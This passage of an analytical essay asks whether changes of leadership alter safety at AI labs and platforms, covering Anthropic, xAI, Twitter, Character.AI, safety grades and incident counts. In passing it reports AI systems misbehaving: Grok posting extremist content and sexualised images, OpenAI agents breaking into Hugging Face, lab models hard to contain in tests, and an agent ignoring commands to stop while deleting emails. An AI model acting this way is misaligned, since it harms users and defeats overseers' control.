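The founders also have a special share, but it did not exist at the time of either decision. Anthropic arranged to issue it just before it first sold shares to the public in November. Lichtenberg (2026) describes its terms in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The seven founders hold the share through a company, and it carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. If most of the founders cannot agree, its votes are split in the same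 proportions as those of public shareholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no end date.

Amodei's job therefore ultimately depends on directors whom the trust selects, and outside investors have little say in it. In June, before the founders' share became public, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported an argument from Harvard Law that investors could overrule the company's mission. The founders' majority makes that much harder while it lasts.

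Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that founders and employees can overrule the trust if they vote together. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees in October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They may be well able to judge whether Amodei is running the company honestly, but they would need help to judge whether a model is safe.

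### xAI under Musk

Musk founded xAI with 11 others and has led it throughout. Six of the others had left by mid-February 2026 and, according to press reports, the rest had gone by the end of March. Few labs have lost so much of their original leadership. The reasons varied. Igor Babuschkin, who left in August 2025, started an investment firm that supports AI safety research, while Greg Yang stepped back because of illness. Musk described the departures of early 2026 as part of a reorganisation.

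xAI was slow to write down its safety rules. It had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework for severe risks, and in February 2025 it produced a draft of eight pages. It said it would revise the draft within three months, missed that deadline, and published a finished *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August 2025. The framework has numerical limits, which is more than some rivals offer, but they are not all demanding. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted requests in tests about biological and chemical weapons. On a test of honesty called MASK, which measures whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure, it must lie less than half the time.

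The worst known incident of 2025 happened six weeks before xAI finished the framework. On 8 July Grok, xAI's chatbot, which publicly answers users on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. On 12 July it apologised for "horrific behavior" and said a change to the code around the model had been active for 16 hours. The change had restored old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

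xAI had dealt with a similar failure two months earlier. In May 2025 Grok had begun raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its instructions. It promised stricter review of such changes and a team to monitor Grok around the clock. Neither measure prevented 16 hours of extremist replies in July. On 9 July, the day after the worst of them, xAI launched its new model, Grok 4. It published no safety report with the model and did not release one until 20 August. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission.

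Grok failed seriously again from late December 2025, when users of X asked it to undress people in photographs and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On 9 January 2026, X restricted image generation on its platform to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. California's attorney general announced another investigation on 14 January, and the same day X said it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors that Grok had made.

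CNN reported that month that Musk had complained to staff about restrictions on Grok's image generator before the scandal, and that three members of xAI's already small safety team had left at around the same time. In February The Verge quoted a former employee who called safety "a dead org at xAI". Musk responded to such criticism by saying that safety was everyone's job at his companies and did not belong in a separate department. CNN and The Verge relied on unnamed sources, who may have had grievances. But the complaint about restrictions fits Musk's years of public statements about censorship, and both incidents occurred in areas where xAI had chosen looser limits than its competitors.

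xAI made its strongest changes after public embarrassment or pressure from governments, under the same leader who had wanted fewer restrictions. The incidents don't show that its models are more dangerous than others in every way. Grok posts its answers on a social network, where its failures are public, whereas a business customer of Anthropic may never report one. There is also no public count of incidents relative to use.

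### Doubts among staff and outsiders

Anthropic has also lost the confidence of some people who take the dangers of AI seriously. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, described the reaction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. He and Coxon seem to disagree less about the danger of AI than about whether someone worried about it should help build it.

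On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported the main charge, that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision on pausing. More than a thousand people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and people who want AI to advance faster. The signatures are evidence of distrust, but the signatories disagree too widely for the statement to be a good guide to what Anthropic should do instead.

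Anthropic's filing supports part of the charge of inconsistency. Mowshowitz reads it as showing that the company's central business plan is to have AI speed up the building of better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. He also notes that Anthropic will not slow down alone. Anthropic gives essentially the same answer as it did in February, that a careful lab does more good at the front of the race than outside it.

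In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and said the company may slow down or hold back. After February, Anthropic's statement about slowing down is a statement of intent, and Amodei can decide whether to act on it.

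The same report covers OpenAI, which had twice paused training that year, so similar doubts arose at two labs with different founders and boards. The most likely common causes are stronger models and a fast race between labs.

### Competition and the founder

Competition explains Anthropic's change of policy better than Amodei's character. He ran the company both when it promised to pause and when it withdrew the promise, and its stated reasons were about what rivals and governments were doing. His opinions may have changed in between, but he would probably have had less reason to change them without OpenAI, Google and xAI close behind.

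Competition explains much less of the difference between Anthropic and xAI. Both need the same chips and researchers, and both compete with OpenAI and Google. Yet Anthropic published its first safety framework almost two years before xAI finished one, and kept a leading model from the public, while xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report the day after a scandal. If competition left their leaders no choice, the two labs should behave more alike. The founder's influence is also visible at xAI, where the instructions and loose image limits that caused trouble matched preferences Musk had expressed.

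Some of the difference between the two companies has causes other than their leaders. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which dislike scandals, while xAI runs its chatbot on a social network that profits from attention. xAI also started two years later and had to catch up. But the founders chose those businesses, so controlling for every such difference would also remove part of the founders' influence.

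A hired successor at either company would inherit its customers, its staff and its competition with other labs. At Anthropic, the successor would also face a board whose majority the trust selects, and the founders would still hold a block of votes unless they left. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is therefore probably larger than the difference a new chief executive could make at either company within a few years.

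## Twitter and Character.AI: new chief executives and what happened to user safety

Twitter, the social network now called X, changed its chief executive in 2022. Character.AI, whose users chat with artificial characters, did so in 2024 and again in 2025. Neither was a frontier AI lab at the time, but the dates of their safety decisions are known. Researchers could also count hateful public posts on Twitter, which outsiders cannot do with private ChatGPT conversations.

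### Musk takes over Twitter

Elon Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. The same day he dismissed the chief executive, Parag Agrawal, the finance chief, Ned Segal, and the head of legal, Vijaya Gadde, who also oversaw the rules on what users could post (Robison, 2022, *Elon Musk’s acquisition of Twitter appears to have closed*). All nine directors lost their seats under the merger agreement, and Musk became the sole director, according to the company's filing (Twitter, 2022). One of the nine, Bret Taylor, became chair of OpenAI's board about thirteen months later. Musk also made himself chief executive (DW, 2022, *Elon Musk dissolves Twitter board, becomes new CEO*).

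Musk agreed to buy Twitter in April, tried to back out, and closed the deal just in time to avoid a trial. The date was set by the legal dispute rather than by an unusually bad month for abuse, so regression to the mean is a minor concern. Users had six months' warning and could change their behaviour before Musk arrived, which is a bigger problem for a before-and-after comparison.

On his first full day in charge, Musk said he would make no major decisions about content or banned accounts until he had set up a "content moderation council" with diverse viewpoints (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2022, *Elon Musk fires Twitter’s board and names himself sole director*). No such council ever met, and on 24 November (Digital Planet, *Hate Speech on Elon Musk’s Twitter*) he announced a general amnesty for suspended accounts. The company also dropped its policy on COVID-19 misinformation and disbanded an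 existing council of outside safety groups.

Musk called his new approach "freedom of speech, but not freedom of reach". Twitter would leave more hateful posts online but show them to fewer people. *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026) describes an analysis by the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, which found that the company's definitions of forbidden content changed little but its penalties became much softer. The company suspended 104,565 accounts for hateful conduct in the first half of 2022 and 2,326 in the second half of 2024. Hateful conduct did not fall by 98% over that period, so most of the drop in suspensions must reflect more lenient enforcement.

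On 4 November 2022 Musk dismissed about half of Twitter's staff. The moderation team lost only 15%, according to *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023). The cuts continued, and by early 2023 the workforce had fallen from 7,500 to fewer than 2,000, according to press reports in a hearing record of the U.S. Congress (2023).

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to obtain more precise figures, which it published in January 2024. Between the purchase and the end of May 2023, the company cut its trust and safety staff worldwide, including contractors, by 30%, much less than it cut its workforce as a whole. But it cut the moderators it employed directly by 52% and the engineers working on trust and safety by 80%. These engineers build and maintain the systems that find abusive posts and limit their reach,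 so Musk was dismissing most of the people who maintained this software while promising to rely on it more.

### Hateful posts before and after

The most thorough study of what followed is *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025), published in *PLOS ONE*. They collected English-language posts from five randomly chosen five-minute intervals each day from 1 January 2022 to 9 June 2023. They selected posts containing a slur from a fixed list, then used Google's Perspective software to discard those that were probably not toxic or were sexually explicit. In hand checks of 100 posts each, 44 were clearly harmful before this filtering and 91 after it. They also counted posts containing ordinary words such as "thing" to allow for changes in overall activity.

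| Estimated weekly average | Before the purchase | After the purchase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +49% |
| Posts with the homophobic slur | 1,310 | 1,737 | +33% |
| Posts with the racist slur | 579 | 822 | +42% |
| Posts with the transphobic slur | 115 | 418 | +263% |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
| Posts with ordinary words | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |

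Hate speech rose by about 38% relative to how much people posted (1.49 divided by 1.08). The worst week was in April 2023, during a boycott of Bud Light over an advertisement with a transgender influencer. Without that week, the number of hateful posts still rose by 44%.

The estimate is based on about 3,000 hateful posts, roughly 38 a week in the sample before the purchase and 56 a week after it. This is enough to show an increase, but these posts are a small and unusual part of the hate on Twitter. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. They estimated that users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in the eight languages studied, compared with some 300 a day in English by the method of Hickey and colleagues. That method uses a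 list of slurs, so it would miss a different trend in hate without slurs.

Hickey and colleagues have good reason not to claim that Musk caused the increase, since hate speech in their data began to rise just before he took over. Stray describes Tufts University data in which people were also using more slurs some weeks before the purchase. Users may have expected Musk to be lenient, or they may have been angry about politics, with American midterm elections due on 8 November. Stray concludes that political events probably mattered more than the purchase. Those events explain the individual peaks well, but a November election cannot easily explain why the rate was still high the following May.

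Studies of shorter periods also found increases in hate speech, but of quite different sizes, depending on the word list and the dates. Hate speech roughly doubled in the weeks after the purchase, according to *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Their later estimate is lower partly because they dropped one very common slur, often used as a general insult. In *X-posing Free Speech*, Arun, Chhatani and colleagues (2024) compared the month before the purchase with the month after and found 33% more tweets containing any of 32 slurs.

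Enforcement was also lax under the old management. Tonneau and colleagues found that 80% of the hateful tweets in their sample were still online five months later. Musk ran the company for nearly four of those five months, so this is an imperfect measure of his predecessors. But they also cite a study from 2020, two years before he arrived, which found that Twitter had removed only 3.6% of hateful English tweets within a month. Twitter removed so few of these tweets that Musk could not have weakened this kind of enforcement very much. He had much more room to loosen the rules on suspensions, which were the stronger penalty.

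### The company's own figures

Twitter said exposure to hate speech went down. Musk tweeted on 23 November 2022 that views of hateful tweets had fallen by a third from their level before an initial spike, and promised weekly data. Stray could find no evidence that the company published it. In July 2023 the company said views of hate speech were 30% below their level before the purchase, according to BestMediaInfo's *More than 99% of content users and advertisers see on our platform* (2023).

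Views are the better measure of harm, because a hateful post does harm only if people see it. But only the company had data on views from before the purchase, and it published neither its definition of hate speech nor its method. It hired an outside firm, Sprinklr, which examined about 550,000 tweets from January and February 2023 that contained at least one of 300 slurs, The Hindu reported. Sprinklr found that the hateful tweets got 67% fewer views than the others. This would support Musk's claim if hateful tweets had a larger audience before he arrived, but Sprinklr did not study that period, and people who post slurs may always have had few followers.

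Stray argues that both sides may be right, because researchers counted posts and the company counted views. If both used the same definition of hate speech, the average hateful post would have to have lost more than half its audience (0.7 divided by 1.5 is 0.47). But likes per hateful post rose slightly, from 2.4 to 2.7, and Hickey and colleagues found that likes track views fairly well. The two sides more likely counted different posts as hateful.

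The figures for likes are also inconsistent. Hickey and colleagues say in one passage that total likes on ordinary posts rose by 4% and in another that they rose by 24%, while their weekly totals imply 32%. Likes on hateful posts rose by more than any of these percentages, but the gap might be much smaller than the paper's introduction suggests.

Musk's management made such research harder. It cut off the researchers' free access to Twitter's data during the study, and the sample of ordinary posts shrank. The European Commission later fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access.

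### The owner, the chief executive and the layoffs

Twitter got a new owner, a new chief executive and mass layoffs within nine days, so comparing averages from before and after cannot separate their effects. The order of events helps a little. According to a study that Stray describes, tweets with hateful terms rose from 84 an hour in the week before the purchase to 398 an hour just after midnight on 28 October. Musk had not yet laid off staff or changed any rules. Users were reacting to the news that he owned Twitter, and the surge soon faded.

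Twitter's leadership chose the softer penalties. Staff shortages did not force the company to restore banned accounts or to delete its protections for transgender users in April 2023. Deleting those protections may have contributed to the rise in transphobic posts, but the Bud Light boycott happened the same month, so the effect of the policy change is hard to isolate.

The layoffs probably explain why Twitter responded more slowly to complaints about hateful content after the purchase. The eSafety Commissioner reported that response times rose by 20% for posts and 75% for private messages. Some cuts would have come under the old management too, which had planned to reduce the payroll by nearly a quarter, The Washington Post reported a week before the sale. Musk cut far more, partly because he had paid a high price for a company that struggled to make a profit.

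Twitter later provided a rough test of whether the owner or the chief executive mattered more. In June 2023 Musk made Linda Yaccarino, who had run advertising at NBC, chief executive, but he kept ownership of the company. *Elon Musk’s Twitter is at a crossroads* (Robison, 2023) covered her early weeks. Yaccarino had good reason to reassure advertisers, yet the 2,326 suspensions in the second half of 2024 came midway through her tenure. In September 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported 300 hateful posts to the company and found 86% of them still online a week later. She may have argued for stricter enforcement and lost. Hickey's data stop within days of her arrival, so they don't show whether hate speech itself changed under her.

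The policy changes were therefore Musk's, and he could make them because he owned the company. It is unclear how much of the 38% rise they caused, because some of it began before he controlled the company and the rest coincided with months of angry politics. His amnesty and softer penalties may well have kept the rate high after the first surge, since they brought back people Twitter had removed and gave other users less reason to fear punishment.

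### Character.AI loses its founders

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021 after leaving Google, which had been reluctant to release a chatbot they had built. In August 2024 Google hired both back and paid to license the company's technology (*Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*). About 30 other employees went with them, according to Contrary Research. Shazeer later became one of Gemini's leaders. Character.AI's general counsel, Dominic Perella, became its interim chief executive, and the company now planned to adapt other developers' models instead of building its own from scratch.

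Perella also inherited the consequences of a user's death. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had died by suicide in February 2024, while the founders were still in charge, after months of intense conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. His family sued in October, after the founders had left, and the company announced measures the same day to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. In December, two families in Texas also sued, and Character.AI introduced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers. The following March, it began offering parents reports on how their children used the app.

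The company adopted these measures while a lawyer was running it temporarily. Hambrick and Mason might expect a lawyer to take a lawsuit seriously, but almost any chief executive would take one seriously if a dead child's family had brought it.

Karandeep Anand became chief executive of Character.AI in June 2025. He had spent 15 years at Microsoft and six at Meta, where he ran business products, according to CNN (2025), and had since been president of Brex, a financial technology company. He had advised Character.AI's board for nine months, so he was somewhere between an insider and an outsider. People Matters reported that Perella stayed as chief legal officer. *Character.AI taps Meta’s former VP of business products as CEO* (Zeff, 2025) described a company trying to grow while dealing with concerns about child safety.

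Anand's first plans included making the safety filters less aggressive, according to Shopifreaks' *Character.AI Appoints Ex-Meta Exec Karandeep Anand as CEO Amid Safety Scrutiny* (2025). Four months later he announced the strictest rule in the company's history, although that plan and his career in consumer products had both suggested he would loosen the rules for users.

### The ban for under-18s

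On 29 October 2025 Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited these chats to two hours a day and lowered the limit in stages (Fortune, 2025). Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. To identify users under 18, the company used its own software and an outside service, with facial recognition or identity documents as a last resort, according to TechBriefly (2025).

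Character.AI said it was responding to regulators, safety experts and parents. In May a federal judge had allowed most of the Setzer family's case to go ahead. In September more families sued, and the Federal Trade Commission ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protected children from harm by chatbots. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. On 28 October, a day before the company's announcement, two US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The bill came too late to have prompted a plan that included new age-checking software, but the company may have known for weeks that something like it was coming.

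Character.AI could also give up its under-18 users and still keep most of its business. It had about 20 million monthly users, and fewer than 10% of them said they were under 18, according to Anand's interview with The New York Times, quoted in *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. The true share was probably higher, since children often lie about their age online.

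Australia's eSafety regulator lists the restriction as in force from 25 November. It is harder to tell whether it made teenagers safer, because Character.AI doesn't publish a count of harmful conversations. Teenagers who get past the age check have the adult version of the app, and some who stop using it will move to other chatbots with weaker protections. The ban is good evidence that the company changed its decision about who may use its product, but it provides little evidence about the incident rate.

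### Would the founders have made the same choice?

Shazeer and De Freitas would have faced nearly all of the same pressure if they had stayed. The death that led to the first lawsuit happened while they led the company, the family named both men as defendants, and the company would still have had to deal with the judge and the senators. Its restrictions also tightened step by step, first under Perella and then under Anand, which looks more like a response to growing legal risk than a sudden change brought by a new leader.

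The founders might still have stopped short of a ban. They had left Google partly because it was too cautious about releasing chatbots, and a founder finds it harder to accept that the original product was unsuitable for some of its keenest users. Anand could say that chatbots were "not the way for entertainment" for teenagers without criticising his own work. A company that still trained its own models might also have valued teenagers' conversations more highly as training data. These are guesses about the two founders' motives, which a large enough lawsuit could have changed.

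OpenAI offers a limited comparison, since it faced similar pressure in the same months without changing its chief executive. After a family sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to their son's suicide, the company added parental controls and changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, but it did not bar teenagers. Both companies tightened their rules, but only Character.AI, under its new chief executive, imposed a full ban. However, ChatGPT helps with homework and much else, while chatting with characters was almost the whole of Character.AI's product. A ban on teenagers would have hurt OpenAI more and been harder to justify, which may explain why the companies decided differently.

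On balance, the founders would probably have restricted teenagers' chats by the end of 2025, and might have taken longer to end them.

### How much each new leader could do

Musk had about as much managerial discretion as any chief executive of a large company can have. He had appointed himself, was the only director, and within months had replaced the senior managers and shed over 70% of the staff. Advertisers could leave and regulators could fine him, but nobody inside the company could overrule him. Within a month, he had changed how Twitter treated banned accounts.

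Anand was hired to run a company that already faced legal action and still employed its previous chief executive. Most of the staff turnover had happened ten months earlier, when the founders took 30 colleagues to Google, so he inherited a fairly settled team. His main early idea about safety was to relax the filters, but outside pressure soon pushed him to tighten restrictions. He could in principle have refused to ban teenagers, but he would have had to defend that choice in court and before Congress.

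Twitter's experience is therefore a poor guide to what a new chief executive could do at most AI labs. The handover at Google DeepMind was more like Anand's appointment, since Koray Kavukcuoglu already worked there and answers to Sundar Pichai. A hired chief executive at OpenAI or Anthropic would answer to a board and depend on staff who could leave for a rival the same week, as OpenAI's nearly did in 2023. Musk could keep Twitter's website running without most of its employees, but a frontier lab that lost most of its researchers would soon have no frontier models to release.

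## All the labs compared: safety grades and incident counts around changes of leadership

Researchers could count hateful posts on Twitter before and after Elon Musk bought the company, but outsiders have no such count for a frontier lab. They have to rely on experts' grades of the labs' safety practices and on incidents that journalists, users and the labs report. Both sources cover many companies, so labs that kept their leader can at least serve as a comparison group.

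### Four report cards

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, has graded AI companies four times. The scores below come from its *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), summer *AI Safety Index* (2025), *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index* (2026). An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3.

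| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change of leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | Same chief executive, several new directors |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | Board dismissed and reinstated the chief executive, November 2023; new director, September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | New head, August 2026 |
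| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | New heads of AI, June 2025 |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | None |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | None known |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | None known |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | None known |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) | None known |

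The timing of the leadership changes makes before-and-after comparison difficult. OpenAI's crisis came a year before the first edition, and Demis Hassabis gave up daily control of Google DeepMind two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence for the latest one. Of the American labs, only Meta put new people in charge of its AI work between the first and latest editions.

For each edition, the institute's staff collect public documents, news reports, test results and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and sort them by indicator. The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six results.

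The institute has changed the test every time. It used 42 indicators in 2024, then 33, 35 and 37, and the panel has had between six and eight members. If one of seven reviewers is replaced by someone who grades a full letter more generously than the person they replace, every company's score rises by about 0.14, more than half of Meta's latest gain, even if no company has changed its practices.

DeepSeek's results give some idea of how noisy the scores are. Its score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half in the next seven, though it had no published safety framework at any point. Letter grades can also exaggerate small changes. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, to just below the 2.3 cutoff. One passage of the July 2026 edition still gives it a C+.

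### Why a grade is mostly about policies and disclosure

Only nine of the 37 indicators are in the "current harms" domain, and most of those are benchmark tests or checks on safeguards. One indicator, new in July 2026, covers serious incidents and the company's response. Ten indicators concern information sharing. A company can score on these by answering the institute's questionnaire, or by endorsing an October 2025 statement organised by the institute that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. In 2024, a company that did not engage with the questionnaire lost a full grade step in the transparency domain.

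In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and one reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, because the panel still found its framework the most detailed.

OpenAI led the risk assessment domain in July 2026, the month its agents broke into Hugging Face. The panel's comment that outside testing of OpenAI's models "was only completed after some period of broad internal use" was more useful than the grade, because the break-in involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

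The grades do carry some information about harm. xAI got an F for current harms in early December 2025, a few weeks before users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. But the panel already knew about Grok's extremist posts from that July, so the low grade did not require much foresight. The Future of Life Institute itself warns that it cannot verify companies' claims, and that it is hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little about them.

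### Meta and Safe Superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg has been Meta's chief executive since he founded it. In June 2025 he put Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, in charge of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, joined Wang to lead product work.

The panel did not consider the new division when it graded the July 2025 edition, so that score is a reasonable baseline. Meta's score rose 0.26 points over the following year. Google DeepMind's rose 0.25 and Z.ai's 0.26 in the same period, without a new head at either lab. Meta's score had also risen 0.41 in the seven months before Wang arrived, partly because the company published its first safety framework. The grades therefore show no sign that the new leaders made a difference.

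Most of Meta's gain came in the latest edition, the first for which it fully answered the questionnaire. Its information-sharing grade rose from D- to D+. xAI, for the first time, did not answer, and its information-sharing grade fell from C to D. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, partly because of these changes in their questionnaire responses.

Meta's grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. Reviewers mentioned a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety and chatbots that acted as sexual companions. The institute had also just added its indicators on incidents and military use to this domain, which may explain some of the fall.

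Meta's clearest change was in how it releases models. It used to publish the weights of its leading models, which lets anyone strip out the safeguards. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released this way, and in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the new division's first model, without publishing the weights. Wang may have argued for this, but Zuckerberg himself announced the more cautious approach, and withholding the weights also stops competitors from using them.

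Safe Superintelligence changed its chief executive at almost the same time. Ilya Sutskever founded the company with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in 2024, after leaving OpenAI. Gross ran it until he left for Meta at the end of June 2025, and Sutskever then took over.

Little about this change can be measured. The Future of Life Institute did not grade the company in July 2025 because it had not deployed a frontier model, and has not graded it since. A lab without users also has few ways to cause a public incident. The only visible hint of a new release policy came in a November 2025 interview, when Sutskever said he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually so that people could get used to it. The original plan to go straight to superintelligence without selling products first was also largely his, so he seems to have changed his mind rather than reversed his predecessor's policy.

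### What incident databases count

Booth (2026), in TIME, describes the AI Incident Database as "a crowd-sourced repository of media reports on AI mishaps". The security firm RockCyber cites 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a 55% increase.

That increase is hard to interpret because the database counts each incident once, however serious it is. An AI-generated picture of a lost puppy, which scammers used to extract a vet's fee, counts as much as a mass shooting that someone allegedly planned with ChatGPT's help.

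The dates are also a problem. In *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), one of the database's editors reported adding 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Of the first 122 listed, only 41 are dated within those three months, and one goes back to 2020. A large group comes from Kosovo because Atherton chose to search its local news, and he warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often a country or company was involved in harm.

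Editors keep adding incidents to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), so the most recent year is always the least complete. A new leader's first year will therefore tend to look safer than it was.

Assigning incidents to a lab is also difficult. The developer is unknown in almost half of the reports, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*. At least four incidents in Atherton's batch involve Meta. In one, its support chatbot reportedly helped people take over well-known Instagram accounts. In another, Meta's director of alignment was the victim of an OpenClaw agent that reportedly tried to delete her emails and ignored her commands to stop. A third concerns layoffs. Simply counting "Meta incidents" would mean holding Wang responsible for all of them.

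The number of incidents varies greatly between databases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards in September 2026, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The OECD builds its list from news articles and includes possible harms. One entry is a warning about AI by China's minister of state security.

Growing use pushes the counts up as well. By OpenAI's figures, ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. With that much growth, a 55% rise in incidents would mean fewer incidents per user. More capable models push the rate up, since they can do kinds of damage that earlier ones could not, so a lab's rate may worsen under a leader who has changed none of its safeguards.

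### What companies must report

Mandatory reports should eventually be more reliable than news stories. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

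The definition is narrow. It covers death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so the duty to report it would probably depend on the deception clause. The law would usually not cover a single user's suicide.

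The European Union's AI Act is broader. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days. Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the Act.

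Neither law gives outsiders a count for each lab. Companies report to the regulators in confidence, and California will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The regulators could compare labs, but they have no baseline from earlier years. Every company's count will also rise at first as its lawyers work out what to report.

### Safety spending

No frontier lab is known to publish its annual safety spending. Outsiders have only a few figures, such as the 20% of computing power that OpenAI promised to its Superalignment team and the 90 people on Google's responsibility team. They do not know what share of chips safety researchers receive, or how many safety staff each lab has from year to year. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

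Anthropic now has public shareholders and must report its total research and development costs, but accounting rules do not require it to report safety spending separately. Any such split would be debatable, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests protects the public and also makes the model easier to sell. A new chief executive could double the safety budget on paper by counting that work as safety.

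### How many years it would take

Suppose outsiders did have a complete count, and a lab averaged 4 serious incidents a year under its old leader. The new leader's first year brings only 2. If the underlying rate has not changed and the incidents are independent, the chance of 2 or fewer is

e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4 + 8) ≈ 0.24.

If the incident rate hadn't changed, about one year in four would be this quiet by luck. If the new leader had halved the rate, the chance of a year this quiet would be 68%. That is less than three times as high, so the quiet year should change a sceptic's mind only slightly.

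Four years of data are much more informative. At the old rate, the expected count would be 16 incidents, and a count of 8 or fewer would occur only about 2% of the time. But if a new leader halved the rate, the count would be 8 or fewer only 59% of the time, so this standard would miss about four in ten such improvements.

Even this is optimistic, because it treats the old average as known exactly. If that average comes from just four earlier years with 16 incidents, there is about an 8% chance that 8 or fewer of the 24 incidents would fall in the later period by luck, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The calculation also assumes that use stayed steady.

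Few leaders or models stay unchanged for that long. ChatGPT turned four in November 2026, when Wang had been at Meta for less than a year and a half. Counting smaller events would reveal a change sooner. If a lab's monitoring raised 400 alerts a year and the rate then halved, the drop would be obvious within a month or two, provided the lab published the alerts and the new leader had not changed what triggers one.

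## Hospitals and nuclear plants: many changes of leadership measured together

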